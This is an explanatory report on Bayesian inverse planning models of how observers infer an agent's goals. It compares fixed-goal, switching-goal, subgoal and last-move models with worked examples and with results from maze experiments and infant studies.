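# Bayesian inverse planning models of agents who switch goals

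## Inferring a goal from what someone does

Inverse planning is a theory of how people work out what someone else is trying to do. According to the theory, an observer has a rough idea of how a person with a given goal would plan, and uses it to infer which goal would have led such a planner to act as this person did. With the Bayesian version, researchers can calculate how much each movement should raise or lower the probability of each goal, then compare the results with the judgments of real observers.

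The standard example, from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), is a woman walking down a street who suddenly pauses, turns and starts running in the other direction. She may be behaving erratically on the way to her original destination, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may be rushing to her next task after finishing an errand the observer knew nothing about, such as posting a letter.

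Each explanation corresponds to a different model. In the fixed-goal model, a person has one goal for the whole sequence of actions, and any movement that does not serve it counts as noise. In the switching-goal model, the goal can change after any action. In the subgoal model, the person may plan from the outset to pass through an intermediate point. The original papers number these models differently. M1 is always the fixed-goal model, but *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) uses M2 for subgoals and M3 for switching, while the 2009 paper uses M2 for switching and M3 for subgoals. The rest of this report uses the descriptive names.

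### Goals, actions and costs

In these models, a goal is a state of the world that an agent acts to bring about. An agent is whoever or whatever is acting. Being at the letterbox is a goal, but the models leave out why the woman wants to be there.

The observer needs a model of planning to predict what someone with such a goal would do. Baker and colleagues use the Markov decision problem, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices. It consists of a set of possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward or penalty for each action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action.

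Their experiments use small mazes viewed from above. The grid in the 2009 paper's first experiment is 17 squares wide and 9 high, with a wall and three goals marked A, B and C. The state is the agent's position and the layout of walls and goals. The agent can stay where it is or step to any of the eight neighbouring squares, unless a wall is in the way. A step always lands where the agent intended, which makes mazes an easy case. Staying put or stepping along a row or column costs 1, and a diagonal step costs √2, which is its length. The costs stop once the agent reaches its goal, so a rational agent will take the shortest route. Baker and colleagues also sketch golf as a Markov decision problem in which each shot costs 1, the state includes the position of the ball, and a difficult shot may end up in many different places.

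Given a goal, every action in every state has a value, usually written Q:

Q(state, action) = −(cost of the action + expected cost of everything still to come before the goal)

The values are all negative, and the best action is the one whose value is closest to zero. In a maze, this is the step that leaves the shortest walk to the goal.

### Noisy choice and the parameter β

If the observer took it for granted that people always choose the best action, one stray step would ruin the inference, because every goal for which that step was second best would drop to a probability of zero. So the agent in these models chooses well only most of the time. The rule is the softmax:

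P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(state, action))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, one computes the exponential for each available action and divides each by their total. The determinism parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action for its goal.

A corridor shows what β does. Suppose the goal is at the east end and the agent can step east, stay, or step west. Suppose too, for easy arithmetic, that after this one move it will walk straight to the goal. Compared with stepping east, staying adds 1 to the total cost and stepping west adds 2. With β = 2, the agent steps east with a probability of 87%, stays with 12% and steps west with about 2%. With β = 0.5 the figures are 51%, 31% and 19%. At β = 0 the goal would make no difference to the choice at all, and as β grows the agent comes ever closer to a perfect planner. (In the papers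 the expected remaining cost allows for the agent's going on choosing in the same noisy way, which alters the figures but not the pattern.)

Inference then runs the planning model backwards, with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability of these actions if the agent had this goal. The softmax rule gives this probability. The second factor is the prior, the probability of each goal before the agent acts. The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal given the actions.

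The likelihood depends on the environment, so the same movement can be evidence for different goals in different environments. An agent that walks around a solid wall may well be heading for a goal just behind it. If the wall has a gap that leads straight to that goal, the same walk is evidence against that goal, because an agent heading there would probably have used the gap.

The observer can also predict what the agent will do next. To find the probability of a future action, the observer calculates how probable it would be under each possible goal, multiplies that by the goal's posterior probability, and adds up the results. This works even in places where nobody has seen the agent move, provided that its goal stays the same.

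### Rationality, and what infants expect

The idea behind the mathematics is older. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people predict one another by taking what he called the intentional stance. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains that one decides to treat something as a rational agent, works out what beliefs it ought to have given its place in the world and what desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as needed. Inverse planning uses the same principle to infer the desire from the action, and β is a way to quantify the downward revision.

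Dennett's version requires the observer to attribute beliefs to the agent. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed a simpler stance for infants, the teleological stance, which relates only an action, a goal state and the physical constraints of the situation, so the infant need not attribute any thoughts to the agent. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, state its principle of rational action: a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable one available towards that goal within those constraints.

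In one experiment, infants watch an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumps over a rectangle to reach a large circle. Once they are used to this, the experimenters remove the rectangle. Infants of 9 and 12 months then look longer when the small circle makes its old jump than when it takes a new, straight path, and developmental psychologists interpret longer looking as a sign of surprise. A comparison group that had seen the same jumps with no obstacle in the way looked equally long at both paths. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe ran a version of this experiment through their first inverse planning model and got the same pattern, with a large difference between the two paths in the obstacle case and a small one otherwise. When no obstacle had forced the jump, the model favoured a more complicated goal that included the curved route,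 so another curved path was not very surprising.

Like the teleological stance, the maze models don't separate belief from reality, because their agents know the whole layout. This matters for the woman in the street. When Baker and colleagues first told her story, they also suggested that she might have realised she was going the wrong way, remembered something she had left behind, or seen someone she wanted to avoid. Each of these explanations starts with her noticing or recalling something. An agent that already knows everything cannot do that, so the maze models can represent her turning around but not what prompted it.

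Infants also seem to expect a goal to last. Amanda Woodward tested this in a 1998 experiment that Woo, Liu and Spelke (2021), in *Open-Minded, Not Naïve*, describe as replicated many times in many labs. Infants watch a person repeatedly reach for a teddy bear and ignore a ball. The toys then change places. Infants of 5, 6 and 9 months expect the person to keep reaching for the bear, and look longer if the hand goes to the old position and takes the ball. Three-month-olds look equally long at both outcomes. Woo and colleagues found that even three-month-olds expected the person to stick with the same toy if the toys had kept moving during the earlier reaches and the person had followed one of them. The younger infants may have been unsure whether the goal was a thing or a place.

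The expectation depends on the infant having first attributed a goal to the agent. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, showed 9-month-olds a red block that approached the only object in the scene, and then added a second object. When the block had detoured round a wall to reach its target, infants looked at the test event for an average of 10.8 seconds if it went to the new object and 7.4 seconds if it went to the old one. When it had made the same detour with no wall there, the averages were 5.1 and 6.0 seconds, which was not a statistically significant difference. The samples were small, with 16 infants in each group, but the result fits the theory well. An inefficient path gives little evidence of a goal, so infants have little reason to expect the block to keep approaching the same object. Early consistency also seems to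 matter. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reviews work by Duh and Wang, who found that 14-month-olds could attribute a goal to a person who later switched objects only if the person's first three actions had all been on the same object.

*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of how infants reason about objects and agents, with 1,899 infants in total. Infants looked about 25% longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a real but small effect (standardised difference 0.29). The evidence on publication bias was mixed, and one correction for it reduced the standardised difference to 0.17.

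Studies that track where infants look before an action is complete raise a harder problem. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019) reports experiments in two laboratories, including a direct replication of an earlier positive result with 11-month-olds. In every experiment, infants looked along the old path rather than ahead to the old goal in its new place. Infants may therefore notice a change of goal after seeing it without using the goal to predict the next movement, so the looking-time results alone do not show that they do anything like inverse planning in real time.

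### The fixed-goal model and its defect

The simplest way to build persistence into the mathematics is to make it absolute. In the fixed-goal model the agent draws one goal at the start and pursues it until it is achieved. The likelihood of a path is then a product with one factor for each step:

P(path | goal) = P(step 1 | goal) × P(step 2 | goal) × … × P(last step | goal)

Multiplying the likelihoods of the agent's steps gives the same result in any order, which is a problem when the agent changes goals. Suppose the corridor from the earlier example is now 21 squares long, with a goal at each end and the agent in the middle, and the two goals start out equally probable. Under the softmax rule, each step east multiplies the odds in favour of the east goal by exp(2β), and each step west divides them by the same factor. With β = 0.5 that factor is about 2.7, so six steps east bring the odds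 to roughly 400 to 1. If the agent then turns round and takes three steps west, the odds still favour the east goal by 20 to 1. The goals become equally probable again only after six steps west, and the west goal becomes more probable after the seventh. With β = 2 the factor is about 55, and after six steps east and three west the odds for the east goal are above 160,000 to 1.

If an agent takes six steps east and three steps west, an observer who assumes a fixed goal reaches exactly the same odds whether the agent reversed direction once or took the steps in a haphazard order, even though the two paths look very different. In 2007, Baker and colleagues derived the testable prediction that people who reason this way would weigh old and recent movements equally and be slow to react when new evidence conflicted with what they had already seen.

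The fixed-goal model can accommodate a reversal only by lowering β, which treats the agent as careless. In the corridor, the path with three steps back is about 64 times more probable at β = 0.5 than at β = 2 if the east goal was the true one throughout. But a low β fits people who know where they are going poorly. Nine straight steps east are about 126 times less probable at β = 0.5 than at β = 2. Baker and colleagues make the general point that a high β fits shortest paths very well and noisy ones very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately well and none closely. A fixed-goal observer of the woman in the street can therefore use only the first of the explanations, that she pursues her goals in a particularly noisy manner, however purposefully she runs.

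## A model in which the goal can change

To represent a change of mind, Baker and colleagues let the agent have a different goal behind each move and added a rule for how one goal follows another. Suppose there are k possible goals. In their 2007 version, the agent keeps its goal from one move to the next with probability 1 − γ. With probability γ it drops the goal for one of the k − 1 others, all equally likely:

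P(gₜ = i | gₜ₋₁ = j) = 1 − γ if i = j, and γ/(k − 1) otherwise

Here gₜ is the agent's goal at move t, and γ is the switch probability. With three goals and γ = 0.1, the agent has a 90% chance of keeping its goal at each move and a 5% chance of switching to each of the other two. The rest of the fixed-goal model, including the softmax rule and β, is unchanged.

The woman who turns and runs is easier to explain if her goal can change. An observer who assumes a fixed goal has to treat every stride in the new direction as noise, but one who allows for a switch has to assume only a single improbable change of goal, after which her strides are what one would expect.

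### Judging the goal as the moves come in

A small example, with illustrative numbers that come from none of the papers, shows how the calculation works. Two goals, A and B, start out equally probable, and γ is 0.1. To avoid having to calculate plans, suppose that each move is towards either A or B. The agent moves towards its current goal with probability 0.8 and towards the other with probability 0.2. In a real maze, these probabilities would vary with the agent's position and the walls. The observer sees four moves towards A and then two towards B.

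In online inference, which statisticians call filtering, the observer judges the current goal from the moves seen so far. Write fₜ(i) for the probability of goal i after move t, and mₜ for the move itself. Then

fₜ(i) ∝ P(mₜ | gₜ = i) × Σⱼ P(gₜ = i | gₜ₋₁ = j) × fₜ₋₁(j)

The sum on the right allows for a switch. For each goal j the agent might have had a moment ago, the observer multiplies its probability by the chance of going from j to i, then adds up these products. The total is the probability of goal i before the observer sees the new move. The observer then multiplies this by how probable the new move would be if i were the goal, and rescales the results for all goals so that they add up to 1.

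After the first move, A has a probability of 0.8. Allowing for a switch lowers this to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second move also fits A, so the two goals now score 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052, which raises the probability of A to 0.92. After the fourth move it is 0.96. The fifth move is the first towards B. Allowing for a switch lowers the probability of A to 0.87. The scores are then 0.174 for A and 0.105 for B, so the probability of A falls to 0.62. The second move towards B lowers it to 0.27.

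A fixed-goal observer of the same six moves would still give A a probability of 0.94, because four moves towards A and two towards B leave odds of 16 to 1 in any order. The order matters to the switching-goal observer, who would give A a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.27 if the two moves towards B had come first.

With the recursion, the observer also doesn't have to list every possible sequence of goals. There are 64 such sequences for the agent's six moves, and with three goals and 13 moves there would be about 1.6 million. Because the next goal depends only on the present one, the observer needs to carry forward just one probability for each goal.

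Engineers use the same procedure to track moving targets. In *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, Yin, Lu and Mou (2025) first allow for a switch and then weigh the new observation, treating every other goal as equally likely unless something more specific is known. They simulated 500 paths on a map with 45 candidate goals, with a target that picked a new goal every 30 to 100 steps. On average, a fixed-goal tracker gave the true goal a probability of 0.17, and one that allowed switches gave it 0.31. A third tracker, which kept the goal fixed but continually re-estimated how deterministic the target was, gave it 0.16, so adjusting the noise did not make up for keeping the goal fixed. Because the simulated targets did change goals, the results show how much worse a tracker performs when it wrongly assumes a fixed goal, but not how often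 that assumption is wrong.

### Judging an earlier goal in hindsight

Sometimes the question is what the agent was after at an earlier moment, given everything it did afterwards. This is retrospective inference, or smoothing. It needs a second quantity, bₜ(i), which is the probability of all the moves after move t if the goal at move t was i. The observer computes it from the end of the path backwards, starting with the value 1 for every goal at the last move:

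bₜ(i) = Σⱼ P(gₜ₊₁ = j | gₜ = i) × P(mₜ₊₁ | gₜ₊₁ = j) × bₜ₊₁(j)

In words: for each goal j that might have come next, multiply the chance of moving to it from i, the probability of the next move under j, and the probability of everything after that. Then add up the results. The judgment in hindsight combines the two passes:

P(gₜ = i | all moves) ∝ fₜ(i) × bₜ(i)

Move 5 is the first one towards B, and only one more move follows, also towards B. If the goal at move 5 was A, the probability of that last move is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If it was B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. Multiplying these by the online probabilities of A and B, 0.62 and 0.38, gives 0.162 and 0.278, so the probability of A falls to 0.37. The last move therefore changes the more likely explanation of move 5 from a slip on the way to A to the start of a trip to B.

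The table gives the probability of goal A at every move of the example.

| Move | Points towards | Fixed-goal model, online | Switching-goal model, online | Switching-goal model, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | A | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 3 | A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 4 | A | over 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 5 | B | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 6 | B | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

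Taking the later moves into account raises the probability that the goal was A at the first move from 0.80 to 0.95, because three more moves towards A followed. It lowers the probability at the fourth move from 0.96 to 0.83, because the agent may already have switched goals by then. In the fixed-goal model the goal never changes, so the probability of A in hindsight is the same, 0.94, at all six moves.

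The model also gives probabilities for whole histories of goals. The most probable history, at 43%, is goal A for four moves and then goal B for two. The history in which the agent wanted A throughout and made two mistakes has a probability of 24%. Two others have 11% each, with the switch one move earlier or one move later. The 0.37 probability of A at move 5 comes mostly from the history with no switch and the one with the later switch.

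### Why old evidence runs out

In the fixed-goal model, it takes a thousand moves towards B to cancel a thousand towards A. With switching, the weight of past moves has a limit. Suppose that after the last move the old goal, A, has probability p. Before the next move, the odds of A over B are

[(1 − γ)p + γ(1 − p)] / [γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)]

If γ is below one half, this ratio is largest when p = 1, where it equals (1 − γ)/γ, or 9 to 1 in the example. It can't go higher because there is always a 10% chance that the agent has just switched goals, however long the history and however sure the observer has become.

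The noisy moves in the example never bring the odds that high. As moves towards A continue, its online probability approaches about 0.964, hardly more than it had after four moves, and the odds before each new move settle near 6.8 to 1. If a thousand moves towards A came before the two towards B, A's final probability would be 0.28 instead of 0.27. With more than two goals, (1 − γ)/γ limits the odds of the old goal over all the others combined. With three goals and γ = 0.1, the odds over any one of the others can reach 18 to 1.

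In the corridor with a goal at each end, a fixed-goal observer with β = 0.5 who had watched six steps east needed seven steps west before the west goal became more probable. With γ = 0.1, the observer needs only two steps west, or one if β = 2.

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the same limit for a different problem, in which an observer has to say which of two sources is producing a stream of noisy data. They call the probability of a change the hazard rate, H, which is the same thing as γ when there are two goals. They also work with the logarithm of the odds, L, so that weighing new evidence becomes addition. Before each new observation, the old belief L shrinks to

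ψ = L + log[(1 − H)/H + exp(−L)] − log[(1 − H)/H + exp(L)]

Their approximations to this formula describe two kinds of forgetting. When the observer is unsure and L is near zero, ψ is roughly (1 − 2H) × L, so the observer loses a fixed share of the belief at each step, which is 20% when H = 0.1. When the observer is confident, ψ levels off at log[(1 − H)/H], which for H = 0.1 is the logarithm of the 9 to 1 limit.

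Glaze and colleagues then tested whether people forget in this way. Their 48 participants saw a star on a screen and had to say which of two triangles had produced it. The source switched between the triangles at a rate that differed from one block of trials to the next. Participants adjusted to the different rates, though imperfectly, and the full formula described their choices better than a model with only a leak or only a ceiling. The task didn't involve inferring goals, so the results don't directly show how people read one another, but they make it more believable that people could do this kind of updating when they watch someone move.

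Baker and colleagues (2009) describe goal switching as "an adaptive forgetting factor". In the switching-goal model, early moves keep their influence while recent moves are ambiguous, and lose it quickly once recent moves point clearly to a different goal. By contrast, an observer who ignored everything older than five moves would lose early evidence even when nothing had contradicted it.

Allowing for goal switches makes forecasts of later goals less certain. The observer must apply the probability of a switch at each future move, with no new moves to serve as evidence. After move 6 in the example, goal A has a probability of 0.27. The forecast for the next move is 0.32, and for five moves ahead it is 0.43. A little further ahead, it is close to 0.5.

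### From a fixed goal to the last-move heuristic

If γ is 0, no goal ever changes and the fixed-goal model comes back exactly. The opposite limit is a goal that the agent redraws at random before every move. In the 2007 rule this happens when γ = (k − 1)/k, which is one half for two goals and two thirds for three. Every goal is then equally likely to come next, whatever the present one is, so earlier moves carry no information. If all goals are equally probable beforehand, the recursion shrinks to

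P(gₜ = i | m₁ … mₜ) ∝ P(mₜ | gₜ = i)

This is the last-move heuristic, which estimates the goal from the most recent move alone. In the example, it gives A a probability of 0.8 after each of the first four moves and 0.2 after each of the last two, and later moves don't change these estimates.

Baker and colleagues included the heuristic as an alternative to their other models. Other psychologists had proposed that people classify movement by simple local cues, such as how fast one object is closing in on another. The version in the 2009 paper still uses the softmax rule and the costs of every route through the maze, and leaves out only the agent's earlier moves. Comparing it with the switching-goal model therefore tests whether people combine evidence over time, not whether they think about planning at all.

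After the six moves of the example, the probability of A is lower for some values of γ between the limits than at either limit. It is 0.94 with γ = 0, 0.76 with γ = 0.01, 0.27 with γ = 0.1 and 0.16 with γ = 0.25, then rises to 0.20 at γ = 0.5, which is the last-move heuristic. An observer with γ = 0.25 gives little weight to the four moves towards A but still combines the evidence from the two towards B. The heuristic uses only the last move, so it gives B a slightly lower probability.

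The 2007 and 2009 papers measure γ differently. The formal details of the 2009 models appear in the doctoral thesis of their first author, Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*. There, γ is the probability that the agent draws a new goal, and the draw can return the goal it already had:

P(gₜ = i | gₜ₋₁ = j) = (1 − γ) × [1 if i = j, otherwise 0] + γθᵢ

θᵢ is the probability of drawing goal i, usually 1/k. When every θᵢ is 1/k, the goal changes with probability γ(k − 1)/k rather than γ, because a draw can return the current goal. In this version, setting γ = 1 redraws the goal at every step, which gives the last-move heuristic. Multiplying a 2007 value of γ by k/(k − 1) gives the equivalent 2009 value.

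With three goals and γ = 0.25, the goal changes on one move in four in the 2007 paper but on one move in six in the 2009 paper. The γ of 0.1 in the two-goal example would be 0.2 on the 2009 scale. Anyone comparing the two papers' γ values, which were fitted to people's judgments, has to convert them first.

The 2007 scale also allows switching rates that the 2009 scale leaves out. When γ is above (k − 1)/k, the observer expects the agent to abandon its goal more often than it would by drawing its next goal at random. With two goals and γ = 0.9, for example, a move towards A is a reason to expect B next. Glaze and colleagues included such rates, up to 0.95, in their triangle task, but these rates make little sense for someone walking through a maze.

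### What the model takes for granted

The chance of a switch is the same at every move, no matter how long the agent has pursued its goal or how close it is to the destination. With γ = 0.1, a goal lasts ten moves on average, and the probability that it lasts through a hundred possible switches is about 1 in 38,000.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes long-lasting goals more probable by having the chance of a switch fall over time. The probability of a switch at step t is 1/(t + 1), so it starts at one half and falls to about 1% by the hundredth step. The chance of getting through a hundred steps without a switch is then 1 in 101. But the limit on how much old evidence can count rises as the history gets longer, so an observer takes longer to notice a late switch.

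Orseau and colleagues asked when it makes sense to describe a moving thing as an agent with goals rather than as a device that merely reacts to whatever is in front of it. In one of their demonstrations, a triangle on a grid heads for one balloon but turns towards another before it arrives. When the agent description allowed only a single goal, the device description made this path about a trillion times more probable. Once it allowed switches, the agent description made the path several hundred trillion times more probable than the device description did. They chose the path to make the point, but it does show that an agent with goals can look like a device if the model doesn't allow its goals to change.

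The switch probability can also depend on what has happened to the agent. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the fixed rate with a small neural network that takes in the agent's whole history, because tiredness and fullness build up over time. In one of their simulations, the agent's chance of giving up rises by 15 percentage points each time it meets a barrier, a pattern that no single value of γ can reproduce.

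The switching-goal model also treats the new goal as unrelated to the old one. Someone who has just posted a letter is probably more likely to go home next than to look for another letterbox, but under the 2007 rule all the alternatives are equally likely. The redrawing rule allows some goals to be more likely than others, through θ, but these probabilities don't depend on the previous goal. One can easily relax this assumption by replacing the single number γ with a table that has a separate probability for every pair of goals. The recursions work as before, although it is hard to know what probabilities to put in the table. Yin and colleagues point out that their tracker already allows this.

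The models' inferences also depend on their list of possible goals, which in the first two experiments of the 2009 paper contained only the three marked locations, A, B and C. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, the models would divide all the probability among these three even if the agent were heading for an unmarked spot by the wall. They might also infer several goal switches if the agent's path happened to point at one letter after another.

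The last, less obvious assumption is that the agent never expects to change its goal, even though it sometimes does. In the 2007 paper, the value of each action is the cost of reaching the present goal if the agent never switches. This keeps the computation manageable, since the observer can solve one planning problem per goal in advance and reuse the answers. But someone who knew they might well change their mind would plan differently. They might stay on a middle route between two destinations for as long as possible, or put off a step that was hard to undo.

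*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how foresight can change what a tempted agent does. Its agents value rewards much more when they are close at hand. Such an agent would rather wait an extra day for $10 more when both payments are a month away, but will take the smaller sum once it is available now. One agent, Alice, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. She doesn't foresee that she will give in to temptation when she gets near the shop, and she ends up there instead. Another agent, Beth, has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route and reaches the café.

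The agent in the switching-goal model plans like Alice. An observer who uses that model can describe her path well enough as a trip to the café that became a trip to the doughnut shop, but can't attribute the timing of the change to the doughnuts. Beth's path is harder to explain because her goal never changes, and she takes the longer route because it might. The observer can only treat the extra distance as noise or invent a passing goal to explain it. Human observers can explain both paths. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people earlier trips to the café, then asked them to rate explanations of the two paths. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's path and to avoiding it for Beth's.

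## How well the model matches people's judgments

To test the models, Baker and colleagues showed people short animations of an agent crossing a room and asked what its goal was. Their 2009 paper reports two such experiments, each with 16 volunteers from MIT. In the online experiment, people saw the first part of a path and judged where the agent was heading at that moment. In the retrospective experiment, they saw the whole path and judged what the agent's goal had been at an earlier point.

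### Judging the goal during the walk

The room was a grid of 17 by 9 squares. Goal A was always in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right, while goal C had four possible places. A wall rose from the bottom edge between the agent's starting point and goals A and B. The wall was solid in some rooms and had a gap in the middle in others. To make a path, the researchers chose the goal it would lead to and, if there was a gap, whether the agent would go through it or around the wall. This gave 36 combinations of room and path. They stopped each path at several informative points, mostly after 3, 7, 10, 11 or 13 moves, and had 99 animations after removing duplicates.

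Participants heard that scientists had filmed an intelligent alien species, that each video showed a different alien moving toward a different goal, and that aliens could pass through gaps but not through walls. Nobody told them that aliens prefer short routes, although this assumption is built into the models. Baker and colleagues argue that people bring such background knowledge to the task, and add that future research should test this directly.

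When the animation paused, the participant picked the most likely goal, then rated each of the others against it on a nine-point scale from "Equally likely" through "Half as likely" to "Extremely unlikely". The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to add up to 1 and averaged them over the 16 people. Participants saw the shortest clips first, so that nobody judged the start of a path after seeing how it continued.

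People's ratings depended on the room as well as on the alien's movement. If the wall was solid, the way round it was essentially the shortest route to both goals A and B, and people rated the two about equally until the alien had cleared the wall and stepped toward one of them. If the wall had a gap, people rated B much less likely by the seventh move of the same walk, because an alien going to B would have taken the shortcut. When the alien then turned toward B, people quickly switched to B. When the alien went through the gap instead, people rated B the most likely goal and A about half as likely, then switched to A when it turned that way. If goal C lay on the same shortest route as B, C's rating went up and the ratings of A and B went down.

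Baker and colleagues correlated each model's probabilities with people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the two lie on a straight rising line. They used cross-validation, which scores a model on data not used to choose its parameters, so an extra parameter, such as γ, doesn't raise a model's score merely by making it more flexible.

| Model | Online experiment | Retrospective experiment |
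|---|---|---|
| Fixed-goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Switching-goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Last-move heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The switching-goal model matched people's ratings most closely in both experiments. In the online experiment, there was strong statistical evidence that it did better than the fixed-goal and subgoal models (p < 0.0001 for each). Its lead over the last-move heuristic was very small, and the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.032). Based on the squared correlations, the switching-goal model explained about 94% of the variation in ratings and the heuristic about 92%.

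### The trials that separate the models

The lead is small because most paths in the experiment pointed fairly steadily at one goal, and all four models made similar predictions on those paths. Baker and colleagues therefore looked separately at the rooms with a gap, after moves 10 and 11. By move 10 the alien was past the wall and its latest steps fitted A and B equally well, but its earlier route still helped distinguish between them, because an alien that had ignored the gap was probably not going to B.

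The table shows what happened when the alien had gone round the wall.

| Moment | People | Fixed-goal | Switching-goal | Subgoal | Last-move heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 10, direction ambiguous | A nearly twice as likely as B | A | A | A | A and B about equal |
| Move 11, still ambiguous | A | A | A | A | A and B about equal |
| Move 11, clearly toward B | B | A | B | B, but only weakly | B |

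The heuristic misses the first two results because it ignores the route. The fixed-goal model misses the last one because it gives the route too much weight. Only the switching-goal model reproduces all three. These trials accounted for all of the heuristic's large errors in the online experiment and most of those made by the fixed-goal and subgoal models.

The ambiguous moves are informative about γ because its value determines how quickly the probabilities of the goals even out during them. For example, suppose an observer who has just seen the alien ignore the gap gives A a probability of 0.8 and B and C 0.1 each, and the next three moves fit all three goals equally well. In the fixed-goal model, A stays eight times as likely as B. In the 2009 version of the switching-goal model, each of these moves multiplies the difference between A and B by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.25, A ends at 0.53 and B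 at 0.23, a ratio of just over 2 to 1. With γ = 0.65 the ratio is only 1.1 to 1, and with the heuristic it is 1 to 1. From this starting point, the participants' ratio of nearly 2 to 1 would correspond to a γ of about 0.3.

The full model matched the online ratings best with β = 2.0 and γ = 0.25, which is consistent with this rough calculation. The fixed-goal model matched them best with β = 0.5, because it can only account for detours as carelessness by the agent.

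Each alien left a visible trail, which the researchers added as a memory aid, and this may have helped the models that use the whole path. Participants could see at move 10 that the alien had gone round the wall. Someone watching a stranger in a street has to remember the route, and might rely more on the latest movement. The experiment can't rule this out.

### Judging the goal in hindsight

The retrospective experiment used the same rooms and paths with 16 people. In each of 95 trials, they watched the alien walk the full length of its path. A red plus sign then marked an earlier point, and they rated which goal the alien "had in mind" there. The researchers left out the marks at move 10 to limit the number of trials, although these had been among the most useful for distinguishing the switching-goal model from the heuristic.

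In this task the models differ much more. The fixed-goal and subgoal models each give the same answer at every mark on a path. In the subgoal model, this is because a planned stop on the way to B leaves B as the final goal. People's answers were generally less certain than in the online experiment, and they varied from mark to mark, approaching the goal suggested by the end of the path as the mark moved closer to it. This is why the correlations for these two models dropped to 0.57 and 0.58.

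The heuristic can give a different answer at every mark, and that alone was enough for a correlation of 0.91 with people's judgments. It uses only the move at the mark, while the switching-goal model also uses the moves before and after it. The switching-goal model's advantage over the heuristic was larger here than in the online experiment (p = 0.017), even without the trials at move 10. The model left about 10% of the variation in people's judgments unexplained, compared with about 17% for the heuristic.

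Baker and colleagues reported an earlier version of both experiments in 2007, with 16 participants in each, 100 online trials and 95 retrospective ones. For the fixed-goal and switching-goal models, they gave the correlation for every combination of parameters they tried, without cross-validation. The next table shows the best correlation over all values of β for each switch probability. The switch probabilities are on the 2007 paper's scale, where 0.67 means that the agent redraws its goal at random before every move.

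| Switch probability γ (2007 scale) | Online | Retrospective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed-goal model) | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.67 (random redrawing) | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The online ratings clearly show that γ is above zero, but they provide little information about its size, because every nonzero value in the table gives a correlation of at least 0.96. The retrospective ratings are more informative, because they count against both a γ as low as 0.10 and random redrawing.

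In the 2007 paper, the subgoal model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.94 in the online experiment, and Baker and colleagues concluded that this experiment ruled out only the fixed-goal model. In the retrospective experiment the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.58 in the 2009 paper, whose main text doesn't explain the drop. The switching-goal model is well ahead of the subgoal model with either figure, but the size of its lead evidently depends on details of how the researchers set up the models.

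The 2009 paper may be a fuller analysis of largely the same ratings as the 2007 paper, so it would be risky to count the two as independent confirmation. Their designs are nearly identical, they have the same number of participants, and the 2009 paper neither cites the 2007 one nor mentions an earlier round of the same experiments. If the ratings are largely the same, the evidence comes from 32 people rather than 64.

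### What the fitted parameters mean

In the 2009 paper, the parameters that best fit people's retrospective ratings were β = 0.5 and γ = 0.65, compared with β = 2.0 and γ = 0.25 for online ratings. In the corridor example, an agent takes the best step 51% of the time when β = 0.5 and 87% of the time when β = 2. With three goals, the agent changes its goal on 43% of moves when γ = 0.65 and on 17% when γ = 0.25. Over a path of 13 moves, the expected number of goal changes is therefore about five with the retrospective parameters and two with the online ones.

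Baker and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference. Participants in the retrospective experiment heard that the scientists were unsure how the aliens chose their destinations, which could have made the aliens seem more erratic. Judging an earlier moment may also be harder, and people who are unsure of their answers give less extreme ratings, which a lower β can reproduce. The difference in γ may have arisen because asking people to infer changing goals made them more inclined to infer goal changes.

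The paper's plots show a lower best-fitting β in the retrospective experiment only for the switching-goal and subgoal models, although the paper reports this for all the models. The best β is 0.5 in both experiments for the fixed-goal model and 2.5 in both for the heuristic. The heuristic's unchanged value makes it less likely that people simply regarded the aliens as noisier in the retrospective experiment, since the heuristic uses β for the same purpose as the other models.

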